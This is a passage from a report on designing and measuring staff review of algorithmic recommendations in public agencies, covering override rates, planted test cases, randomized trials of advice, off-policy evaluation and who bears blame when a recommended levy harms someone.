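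The clerk's first answer should include the next step as well when the recommendation comes from a learned policy. A clerk who writes only "phone call" is comparing it with "warrant" on this month's results, and the warrant will look pointless. Writing "phone call, then a warrant if there is no answer" lets the clerk compare two plans.

For less serious actions, a less demanding version is to show the evidence first and the recommendation only after the clerk has opened the main documents. The Colorado child-protection teams did something similar when they heard the full report before looking up the score. This makes complacency harder, though a clerk can still click through documents without reading them. In a random tenth of cases, the agency could also ask clerks to decide before seeing the recommendation. That keeps staff in practice and records what they would have done without advice,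 which the agency needs to estimate the adherence level.

### Reasons, alternatives and uncertainty

Explanations often make people accept advice without helping them judge it. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, reports that explanations raise acceptance more than they improve joint performance. Explanations reduce overreliance only when they make checking the answer easy compared with doing the task. Selten and colleagues cite an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations.

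*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) found that explanations in any form increased citizens' trust, perhaps because people took them as a sign that the government was making an effort. Selten and colleagues found no significant effect on officers, but if staff did react as the citizens did, a poor explanation would reassure them about as well as a good one.

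A useful explanation gives the clerk something to check, which "This action has the highest expected long-run return" does not. If the explanation is "A warrant now allows a levy next month on the bank account confirmed in March," the clerk can find out whether the account is still open and whether anyone will have time to carry out the levy. The clerk can also see why the policy recommends the warrant, instead of seeing only a $20 loss.

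Even a list of checkable facts can discourage checking. The Allegheny tool showed workers a score without the facts behind it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* points out that seeing those facts might have exposed the false zeros, or might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records. Linking each fact to its source document would lower that risk, because the clerk could check it in one click.

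Showing staff the next-best action is easy and lets them see how much the two options differ in expected return. In the tax example at the start, filing a warrant had an expected return of $426.50 and another phone call about $407. A clerk who sees only "file a warrant" cannot know that the alternative is worth nearly as much. When both figures are on the screen and the gap is this small, even a modest reason to phone, such as the debtor having just changed jobs, justifies an override. If the gap were $300, the clerk would need a stronger reason.

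These figures are still estimates, and the gap between them does not show how far to trust them. The EU supervisor recommends confidence scores for this purpose. Moghaddam and Alipour describe *conformal prediction*, a method that has measurably improved people's decisions. The system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one in, say, 90 percent of cases, and a larger set means the answer is less certain. The method suits diagnoses better than recommended actions, because an agency rarely finds out which of four actions would have been best for a debtor. A tax office could instead show how many similar past cases the estimate is based on.

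Any measure of confidence can be wrong in the unusual cases where staff need it, because systems often cannot detect the limits of their own abilities, as EDPS warns. A high score may also make staff complacent. If clerks learn to check only the cases marked "low confidence", they will miss errors in high-confidence recommendations. An agency should therefore include some high-confidence recommendations among the cases that get a full check.

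Using a language model to write the explanations creates another problem. Moghaddam and Alipour report that language models seldom expressed doubt unless prompted, and were strongly overconfident when they did. In experiments, this led people to rely on them too much.

### Time and effort

The time a review takes limits how many recommendations an agency can sensibly send to staff. New York's tax system gave staff just over 8,000 pieces of work a week. Reviewing that many recommendations at ten minutes each would take 1,333 hours a week, the work of about 36 full-time clerks. At two minutes each, about seven clerks could do it, but they would have little time to open any documents.

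An agency can estimate how much time a review needs by timing clerks who decide similar cases without advice. If they take ten minutes per case and the office has enough staff to review only a fifth of cases at that speed, it does better to review the most serious fifth properly than to give every case two minutes. For the rest, the agency either lets the system decide without review or removes those decisions from the policy's options, depending on how much harm an error would do. Daily targets for closed cases undermine the time set aside for review, because they reward clerks who leave letters in the case file unread.

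Written reasons also take time, and staff tend to avoid the choice that requires them. Beck and colleagues tested a similar effect with 2,784 US crowdworkers, who checked carbon emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, so paying staff to be accurate probably wouldn't solve the problem. Attitudes had the strongest effect, with people sceptical of AI catching more errors than those who liked automation.

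Copying a number from a table is far simpler than judging a debtor's case, and crowdworkers have no client in front of them. Still, the result fits the rarity of overrides in Polish job centres. The Swedish caseworkers show, however, that having to give a reason does not always stop staff from overriding a recommendation.

An agency has three options, and the choice depends on which mistake it fears more:

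- **Reasons for overriding only** make acceptance the easy choice. This suits cases where departing from the recommendation is the graver error, such as closing a report about a child in danger.
- **Reasons for accepting only** make refusal the easy choice. This suits levies and wage deductions, where a wrong action does more damage than a delay.
- **Reasons for both** take away the advantage of either choice but cost the most time. They also tempt staff to paste in the same sentence every day.

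The form could discourage pasted text by asking reviewers for the one fact in the file that decided the case, with a link to the document. An entry such as "Hospital letter of 3 May" takes seconds to type and is hard to reuse for the next debtor.

How managers use the written reasons matters as much as who has to write them. EDPS notes that staff may avoid overriding a recommendation because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. If managers read only the explanations for overrides, accepting is safe for staff even when the recommendation is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that having to answer for a decision reduces automation bias. To get that benefit, managers have to question a sample of acceptances in the same way as overrides.

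### Teams and second readers

In Colorado, teams of about five people made better decisions with a risk score. In Allegheny, hotline workers often departed from wrong scores without discussing them as a team. Neither study compared teams with individuals, so they do not show which is better. A team brings more knowledge to a case, but a 15-minute discussion among five people uses 75 minutes of staff time, which one person could spend reading the file.

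If a team sees the recommendation first, all five members may anchor on it. A team can avoid this by having each member write down an action before anyone looks at the recommendation. This also makes disagreement harder to ignore than if members kept their doubts to themselves.

An agency can require a second reader for serious actions. If each reader misses 40 percent of wrong levies and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16 percent. But if both miss the same levies because they have seen the same persuasive recommendation, the figure stays at 40 percent.

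Two readers who see the same recommendation may well make the same mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite evidence from data labelling that people who correct a computer's suggestions make more systematic errors than people who start from scratch, whose errors are more random. They also warn that agreement between reviewers can exaggerate quality when all of them saw the same suggestions. The second reader should therefore see the file without the recommendation or the first reader's decision.

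A second reader also blocks some sound actions. If each reader wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound levies and either one can block a levy, the office loses almost 10 percent of them. It can limit the loss by sending disagreements to a third person instead of dropping those levies.

Allegheny used its second person differently, requiring a supervisor to approve a decision not to investigate a child with a top score, but not a decision to follow the label and investigate. This rule guards against careless overrides and may suit an agency whose worst error is missing a child in danger, but it doesn't catch wrong recommendations that workers accept. If a tax office used the same rule for levies, supervisors would check decisions to reject a recommended levy but not decisions to take money from a debtor's account.

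### Labelling exploratory recommendations

An agency has to decide whether to tell the clerk that a recommendation is exploratory. Both choices can spoil the review or the learning.

If a deliberately strange recommendation isn't labeled, it looks like a mistake to the clerk. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than people overall. A few strange recommendations could therefore undo the trust that clerks developed in the policy on ordinary cases. The opposite reaction is worse. Clerks who know that some strange recommendations are deliberate, but not which ones, can easily excuse any real error as deliberate.

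If the system labels exploratory recommendations, clerks may reject most of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are exploratory and clerks reject 40. The remaining ten are too few to learn much from and are unlikely to be typical. If clerks approve the new action only for the debtors who are easiest to collect from, it will look more effective than it is.

Labelling is still the better choice when staff decide individual cases, because a clerk cannot weigh a recommendation without knowing what it is for. The label should give the expected cost in that case and what the office hopes to learn, for example: "A letter is expected to bring in $8 less than a call. We have tried it with only 12 debtors like this one."

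An agency can also change the order of the steps to prevent refusals from distorting the results:

1. The policy lists the actions that it considers close enough in value to be worth comparing, such as a letter, a phone call and a field visit.
2. The clerk crosses out any that would be wrong for this debtor. If the debtor has just left hospital, that might be the visit.
3. The program picks at random from the rest, with known probabilities.
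4. The log records the crossed-out actions, the probabilities and the action taken.

The clerk now decides which contact methods to allow before one is chosen at random, so the clerk's judgement cannot selectively remove results afterwards. The office can compare letters with calls among all the debtors for whom clerks allowed both. It learns nothing about how visits would work for debtors for whom clerks ruled visits out, which is a reasonable trade-off for not visiting them.

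Some actions should never be exploratory. An unneeded swab at the Greek border did little harm, but a levy imposed as an experiment does as much damage as any other levy, even if a clerk approves it.

### When retraining changes the advice

After an update, staff need to know what has changed and whether it is an improvement, so a notice that only announces the update is not enough. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested ways of showing people how an updated policy differs from the old one. It used a simple computer game in which a learned policy moved a figure around a grid to collect coloured balls and avoid lava. In each of five rounds, the 280 online participants corrected the policy's moves, and the program then proposed a new policy that fitted their corrections. The new policy was sometimes worse, and most participants learned in advance that this could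 happen.

One group got only a text notice, and the update took effect automatically. The others watched the old and new policies play side by side and chose between them. They saw the policies play on the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

When an update made the policy worse overall, participants who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7 percent of the time. Those who saw the familiar board chose correctly 42.0 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. They saw the update fix what they had complained about but missed what it had broken elsewhere. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so satisfaction would have been a poor guide to which display worked.

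The participants were not experts and had no clients, and even with the best display they accepted more than a quarter of the harmful updates. Still, the finding is easy to apply in an office. For example, if clerks complain that the policy files warrants against people who are disputing their bills, managers will be tempted to demonstrate the update on disputed bills, but they should also show the cases where the advice has changed most.

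The agency can find these by running both policies on last month's files before the new one goes live. It then tells staff how many recommendations changed, and from which action to which. Unlike the game, which had a known score for every board, a tax office has only the policies' own estimates. If the new policy overvalues early warrants, a list ranked by its estimates will show those warrants as the biggest improvements. It is safer to rank the changes by their effect on the debtor, with changes from a letter to a levy near the top, and to add a random sample of the rest. Experienced clerks can then judge the old and new advice side by side without knowing which is which.

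A notice to staff might read: "From Monday, the policy recommends a warrant after two unanswered calls instead of three. This would have changed 140 of last month's 2,000 recommendations. The policy now takes disputed bills into account, so a dispute alone no longer justifies an override." The last sentence is needed because the update makes some of what clerks know about the policy obsolete. Without it, they would keep overriding recommendations to correct a fault that no longer exists, which would introduce errors.

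None of this works if the policy changes a little every night. An agency that relies on staff review should group the changes into dated releases, perhaps one a quarter, and keep the old version ready for use. For the first few weeks after a release, it can ask clerks to decide the kinds of cases where the advice has changed before they see the recommendation. Clerks have no experience yet of where the new advice goes wrong, and they can learn little about that from a good record under the old version.

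## Measuring whether staff review improves decisions

The override rate, which is how often staff reject a recommendation, is the easiest thing to measure about staff review because the software can count it. The rate doesn't show whether staff reject the right recommendations.

### What the override rate hides

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong, meaning another available action would have turned out better. Staff override 60 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong and 40 are right. The *catch rate*, the share of wrong recommendations that staff override, is 20 out of 50, or 40 percent. Staff miss 30 wrong recommendations and replace 40 right ones, so errors rise from 50 to 70.

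Some errors may do more harm than others. If following a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as a mistaken override, the total harm is 50 × 5 = 250 without review and 30 × 5 + 40 = 190 with it. Review then reduces harm even though it increases the number of errors. The table compares this office with two others that have the same override rate.

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Errors | Cost |
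|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 | 250 |
| 60 overrides at random | 3 | 57 | 104 | 292 |
| 60 overrides, as in the example | 20 | 40 | 70 | 190 |
| 60 overrides, every error caught | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Review with an override rate of 6 percent can therefore be harmful or nearly perfect. The staff in the example do far better than chance, since a third of their overrides reject wrong recommendations when only one recommendation in 20 is wrong. They still add errors overall because they have many more right recommendations to reject by mistake.

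In the example, staff make two mistaken overrides for each error they catch. Ignoring staff time, review is therefore worthwhile if a missed error does more than twice as much harm as a mistaken override. Managers should set this ratio of harms before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick one that justifies their current practice. The calculation assumes that staff who reject a wrong action choose a right one. With several actions available, a clerk can reject a wrong levy and file an equally wrong warrant.

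### Planted test cases

A real office could not fill in this table from its records, because it doesn't know which 50 recommendations were wrong. A second reader can check all 60 overrides, but the 30 missed errors are among the 940 acceptances. Rereading 100 of those acceptances would turn up about three errors.

The agency can estimate the catch rate more quickly by planting cases with recommendations it knows to be wrong. It can copy closed files in which a complaint or appeal exposed an error, change the identifying details, and put the copies in the normal queue. If a clerk approves a planted recommendation, the software must stop the action from taking effect. Some planted cases should recommend "no action" where the debtor needed help.

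The margin of error for a catch rate p measured on n planted cases is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 cases and a catch rate of 40 percent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 26 to 54 percent. With 200 cases, the margin is about 7 points. If 20 clerks split those 200 cases, each would see only ten, and the margin for each clerk would be about 30 points, so managers should not use the results to rank staff.

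Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep staff more alert than usual. If the office adds 50 planted errors to the 1,000 cases in the example, the error rate almost doubles, from 5 to 9.5 percent. Spreading 200 planted errors over a year with 12,000 recommendations raises it only to 6.6 percent. The planted errors should stay about equally difficult from one year to the next, or the catch rate will change even if staff are reviewing just as well as before.

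Planted cases can only contain errors that somebody has already recognized. They can test whether a clerk notices a hospital letter that rules out a levy, but they are much less useful for testing whether a clerk can tell that a warrant is premature, because often nobody knows whether it is.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

To find out whether review improves results for debtors or the public, the agency has to compare outcomes, but it sees outcomes only for the actions it took. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they decide to investigate.

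Comparing outcomes between the recommendations that staff followed and those they overrode is misleading. If clerks refuse to levy debtors who sound ill, and ill debtors pay less whatever the office does, the overrides will look like failures even if every one was right.

The agency can avoid this by showing the recommendation in a random half of cases and hiding it in the rest. Staff decide every case, so the design works even where the law requires a person to decide. The two groups contain similar debtors on average, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from staff seeing the recommendation.

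When testing a learned policy, the office should assign each debtor to one group for the whole case, since showing advice for the warrant and hiding it for the levy would test only part of the plan. The office also has to wait for the late rewards. If the amount collected per debtor has a standard deviation of $400, the office needs about 6,300 debtors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a $20 difference.

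As with the child-protection score that appeared only in the morning, staff may apply what they learn from the advice to cases where it is hidden, which makes the benefit look smaller than it is. Assigning whole offices to one group or the other reduces this problem but requires a larger trial.

### A randomized trial of bail advice

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a predictive risk score rather than a learned policy. The assessment scores an arrestee's risk of missing court, being arrested again, or being arrested for a violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail, which the arrestee must deposit to be released, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the assessment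 in 1,891 first-arrest cases.

The judge can make two mistakes: releasing someone on a signature bond who is then arrested again, or demanding cash from someone who would not have been arrested again if released on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly, but the trial can show whether advice makes it more common. The invented figures below, for 1,000 arrestees in each group, show how.

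| | Signature bond, arrested again | Signature bond, not arrested again | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without advice | 150 | 600 | 250 |
| Judge with advice | 140 | 590 | 270 |

Advice prevented ten mistakes of the first kind. Because the groups were assigned at random, each contains about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. With advice, ten fewer of these people got one, so ten more must have faced needless cash bail. We can therefore conclude that the total number of mistakes is unchanged without knowing how many of the 250 or 270 needed bail.

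In the real trial, the judge departed from the recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases when it was hidden and 24.5 percent when it was visible. Showing the recommendation therefore changed some decisions, but it did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. It removed only about a fifth of the disagreements, which puts the adherence level near 0.19 if seeing the recommendation never led the judge to decide against it.

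Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge with the formula acting alone, although the trial had no formula-only group. The later record shows which was right when the formula recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, but not when the formula recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash. For the second kind of case, the researchers calculated the best and worst results the formula could have had, which gives a range.

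Even with that uncertainty, the formula alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. The judge's decisions were clearly preferable if one needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one missed new arrest. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive, including for anyone who thinks a missed arrest is worse. The formula was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

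The results come from interim data on about 40 percent of the cases enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final analysis. The method also counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have been arrested again after a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented the arrest. Still, other evidence from courts also shows little benefit. In *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre reviews research on risk assessment and concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a sentencing tool that changed sentences but did not produce the public safety gains its designers expected. Judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time.

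The direction of overrides differs between courts. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that judges in several US jurisdictions often override recommendations to release people. In Dane County, judges were more lenient than the formula in most disagreements. An agency should therefore count overrides towards harsher actions separately from those towards milder ones.

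### Staff, algorithm, or both

A much larger body of experiments compares people alone, an algorithm alone, and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

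When people were better than the AI, people working with the AI did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, still below the AI's own score. In identifying birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the algorithm.

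Dane County does not fit this pattern well. The judge made fewer needless cash bail decisions than the formula, but seeing the formula's advice did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. The child-protection trial in Colorado is more encouraging, because Grimon and Mills estimate that staff who see the score would do better than the algorithm alone.

Two later analyses add to the 2024 findings. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The analysis excludes simple predictive models, so the systems in the 2024 study are closer to those most agencies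 use. In the new data, dividing a task between people and AI was associated with better results, though the studies that did so may differ in other ways.

The typical experiment may also put people at a disadvantage by not telling them the right answer after they decide. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found only ten in which participants got this feedback in at least some conditions. In those conditions, people working with AI did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (g = 0.12). In conditions without feedback, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). The difference is tentative, and no experiment assigned feedback at random. When participants received explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the stronger of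 the two (g = −0.31).

Many public staff get no feedback on their decisions. A clerk who files a warrant may never hear whether the levy worked, so an agency should not assume that experience has taught its staff when to trust a policy's recommendations. It could send each clerk the results of past cases, including those in which the clerk followed the recommendation. This feedback is limited because it covers only the action taken, and the result may be partly luck.

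Vaccaro and colleagues' findings also give an agency a reason to compare staff and policy on each type of action before designing the review. If the policy alone performs better than staff alone, letting staff override any recommendation will probably reduce accuracy, and staff may do more good by checking for specific facts that the policy lacks.

### When staff do not follow the advice

A trial that randomizes whether staff see the advice measures the effect of showing it. The agency may also want to measure the effect of the recommended action itself, which is harder because staff choose who receives it. The agency can estimate this effect by using the random assignment as an *instrument*, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing the action.

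Suppose a policy recommends payment plans for 2,000 debtors, and the office shows clerks the recommendation for half of them. Clerks offer plans to 30 percent of debtors when the recommendation is hidden and 50 percent when it is shown. The average payment per debtor, with or without a plan, is $400 in the first group and $412 in the second. Showing the recommendation added $12 per debtor by leading clerks to offer plans to another 20 percent of them, so each extra offer brought in an average of $12 / 0.20 = $60. Dividing by 0.20 also magnifies the uncertainty, so a $10 margin of error on the $12 becomes a $50 margin on the $60.

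This calculation requires that the advice affect payments only through the plan. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri make the same assumption to separate how staff respond to advice from how actions affect a case. The assumption would fail if clerks who saw the recommendation also spent longer on the phone with the debtor. The calculation also assumes that no clerk refuses a plan *because* the policy recommended it.

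The $60 applies only to debtors whose clerk changed course because of the advice, so it can't show whether overriding a recommendation helps. To find out, the agency has to carry out some of the recommendations that clerks reject. If the choice is between a letter and a phone call, the software could do this for a random fifth of overrides, after the agency tells staff that it will. If the rejected recommendations turn out better than the clerks' choices, the overrides are harmful.

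An agency can't do this with levies, or wherever the law gives the decision to an official. It can instead compare staff who often override recommendations with staff who rarely do, provided it assigns cases to them more or less at random. Angelova and colleagues made this comparison for judges, and Rambjer made it for Swedish caseworkers. The comparison requires many cases, and it fails if the staff who override more also differ in other ways that affect the outcome.

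### Estimating results from old records

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. It extends the weighting that Greece used to evaluate its border tests:

estimated return = average of (new policy's chance of taking the recorded action / old system's chance of taking it) × reward

If the old system phoned 20 percent of debtors at random and the new one would phone everyone, each recorded call counts five times, which is the ratio of the new probability of a call to the old one. For a series of decisions, the program multiplies these ratios. If the new policy would phone three times in a row, only 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, of the old cases match it, and each gets a weight of 125. Out of 10,000 debtors, the estimate would use about 80.

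As in Greece, this works only if the old system sometimes took the action in similar cases. *Optimal Policy Learning with Observational Data in Multi-Action Scenarios* (2024) discusses weak *overlap*, where the records contain too few such cases to estimate the action's effect.

The method also assumes that nothing outside the records influenced both the action and the outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains that in a hospital, the data would have to include everything doctors used to choose a treatment. Agencies often keep staff in the decision because they know things the data omit, and in those cases the assumption fails. *Dynamic Causal Effects Evaluation in A/B Testing with a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2020) gives an example in which people intervened to balance supply and demand during severe weather or big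 events that were missing from the records.

An agency that did not log the probability of each action may try to estimate it from past cases. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows with artificial data that this can produce severely biased results, and that the usual checks don't reveal the problem. According to *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions in a case if unrecorded facts affect all of them. For example, if each decision's ratio is 10 percent too high, the weight after ten decisions is 2.6 times what it should be.

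An agency can avoid much of this problem by evaluating recommendations instead of actions. If the system picks recommendations with known probabilities, a clerk's private knowledge cannot have influenced which one it picked. The agency can then estimate what would happen if the system recommended more phone calls, counting the clerks' reactions as part of the result. The estimate assumes that clerks will react to the new policy's recommendations as they did to the old one's, and it doesn't show how either policy would perform without clerks.

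### Retraining on what staff decided

Some overrides by experienced staff reflect knowledge that the policy lacks and could help improve it, but others reflect haste, habit or prejudice. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override low-risk scores for Black defendants. A system trained to copy those overrides would learn to treat Black defendants more harshly.

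One proposed safeguard is to learn from staff decisions only where experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method that combines such decisions with observed outcomes. The method performed best in simulations except in one failure mode. An agency should be particularly wary of agreement that comes from a shared bias, because experts can agree and still be wrong.

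Agreement with a recommendation is even weaker evidence that review improves decisions, because the recommendation may have caused the agreement. Albright found that lenient bail recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame for a mistake if an algorithm had recommended leniency.

Suppose clerks deciding alone would file a warrant in 40 percent of one type of case. The policy recommends a warrant in all of them, and clerks who would have done something else follow it half the time. Clerks now file warrants in 70 percent of cases, the original 40 percent plus half of the remaining 60. If the agency retrains the policy to copy staff decisions, the policy will learn that clerks usually favour a warrant, although they would file one in only 40 percent of cases on their own. The next version will recommend warrants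 with more confidence. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues warn of such self-fulfilling loops when a model's output strongly influences its future training data.

It is safer to train the policy on outcomes than on staff agreement, and to keep a random group of cases in which staff decide without advice. Overrides are most useful for finding out what information the policy lacks, which lets the agency use staff knowledge without treating every staff decision as correct. If 30 clerks reject levies because of hospital letters, the agency can add a field for serious illness, check whether it improves the estimates, and test the new version on planted cases before release.

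None of this is possible without a good log. Besides the outcome and the probability of each recommendation, it should contain the following:

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, and whether staff saw it | Nobody can distinguish advice that staff followed from a choice they made alone |
| The action taken | Training credits the recommended warrant with money that a phone call brought in |
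| The version of the policy | Errors from an old version count against the new one |
| The reason for the decision | A clerk's knowledge of an illness looks the same as a dislike of levies |

When staff give a reason, they should cite a fact or document where possible. They also need a way to record that the system's facts are wrong, because the remedy is to correct the data before retraining.

### Measures and when to act

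An agency should set its limits before it looks at the results. These measures cover the main ways in which review can fail:

| Measure | Reading that calls for action | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted cases | Below the agency's minimum, even at the top of the margin of error | Give staff fewer cases or better evidence; pause the gravest actions |
| Mistaken overrides for each error caught | Higher than the cost ratio, which is 5 in the example | Find out why staff reject sound advice; limit overrides to specific grounds if the law allows |
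| Results with and without advice | No worthwhile gain when the trial reaches its planned size | Stop showing the advice for that action, or change the policy |
| Results of rejected recommendations carried out at random | Clearly better than the results of overrides | Reconsider whether that action needs review |
| Override rates by office and by group of people affected | A sudden change, or a gap that the cases do not explain | Read a sample of files to see whether staff or the policy changed |
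| Log entries with no reason or policy version | More than a few percent | Postpone retraining until the records are complete |

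## Who answers when a recommended action is wrong

A low catch rate shows that staff review is failing, but not who should answer for the harm. Several people usually contribute to a wrong action, and most of them never see the case.

### A levy approved in two minutes

In a hypothetical case, a woman owes a state $1,800 in tax. A learned policy recommends a levy on her bank account, and an officer approves it in two minutes. Her file contains a hospital letter showing she is ill and has stopped working, but the policy does not use letters and the officer did not open it. The levy empties her account, she misses her rent, and her landlord starts to evict her.

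The officer could have opened the letter and refused the levy. But the office expects each officer to close 200 cases a day, which allows two minutes per case, and nobody had told the officers that the policy does not use letters. The officer could also have warned someone that the pace was too fast, if the office had a safe way to do that.

The manager who set the target could see from the software's logs that officers seldom opened attachments. Fixing this did not require more staff. If 20 of the 200 daily cases are levies, spending ten minutes on each takes 200 minutes and leaves 200 minutes for the other 180 cases, which are mostly reminder letters.

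Officials defined the reward as dollars collected minus the cost of staff time, so an eviction did not lower it. They could have foreseen that levies would leave some people without rent money. They could have included a penalty for that harm in the reward, or written a rule that leaves a month's rent in the account.

The vendor knew which facts the policy uses, so it could have made the screen list the documents the policy does not use. It could not have known that officers would have only two minutes unless the agency told it.

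The agency head approved the launch and assured legislators that an officer would check every levy. A test with planted cases would have shown whether officers could check a levy in two minutes. The head could have ordered the test or kept levies off the policy's list of actions.

The officer was the last person who could have stopped this levy, but has the least power to prevent another. If the office dismisses the officer, a replacement will have the same target and use the same policy.

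Legal fault depends partly on which standard a court applies. Gilbert and colleagues describe two standards in their white paper on rewards. Under *strict liability*, a producer is responsible for harm even if nobody intended it. Under *negligence*, designers are at fault only if they acted irresponsibly and could have foreseen and prevented the harm. If the vendor's manual warned that the policy ignores letters, the agency head could have foreseen the problem. If the vendor knew and didn't say so, it bears more of the fault. Without a written record, the vendor and the agency head can each claim that the other knew.

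### Blame and the nearest human

The officer is still the person most likely to be blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technical system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. No instrument showed them the level of cooling water directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also tolerated a troublesome filter for weeks. Two weeks after the accident, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline.

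Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots stalled the plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Elish points out that certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over. Under those rules, a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure. A tax office would create the same gap if it tested the policy's forecasts and the officers' knowledge of procedure, but not whether officers could catch a wrong levy.

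Elish studies how the American public and press assign blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents cannot show how often operators take the blame. In an exception she describes, the manufacturer got the blame after a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the story became public. Elish concludes that operators are most exposed to blame just after a highly publicized accident.

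The levy case looks more like the plane crash than the radiation machine. The woman's file contains the officer's approval and the unread letter, but not the reward or the daily target.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green argues that oversight rules encourage this kind of blame. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a system makes alone, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. His argument has four premises:

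1. These policies let agencies use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees the decisions.
2. People cannot reliably provide that oversight.
3. The policies therefore leave the risks in place while making officials and the public less worried about them.
4. When harm occurs, the policies direct attention to the person who was supposed to prevent it.

He concludes that such policies legitimize faulty tools and let agency leaders and vendors avoid responsibility. His evidence comes mostly from risk scores and facial recognition, not reinforcement learning.

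The first premise is fairly secure, although some of the laws also require testing or impact assessments. Green supports the second by going through each kind of rule. A token approval can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions, and staff discretion often makes results worse, as in many bail cases. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Rules that require "meaningful" input usually depend on staff understanding the system and thinking independently, but explanations often don't help, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. The task is also a poor fit for staff, because agencies ask them to judge the predictions of an algorithm that was adopted because it predicts better than they do.

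For the third premise, Green uses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score that is not allowed to change any sentence is useless, and that a score good enough to change sentences should not need a judge's discretion to make it safe. The second half of this reply goes too far, because a score can be useful but incomplete, like a medical test that a doctor reads alongside the patient's symptoms.

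Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

The second premise is the weakest, because staff sometimes do catch errors. Green acknowledges that hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores, but counters with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The trials in Colorado and Dane County, published since then, are harder to dismiss, because both give some evidence that staff did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

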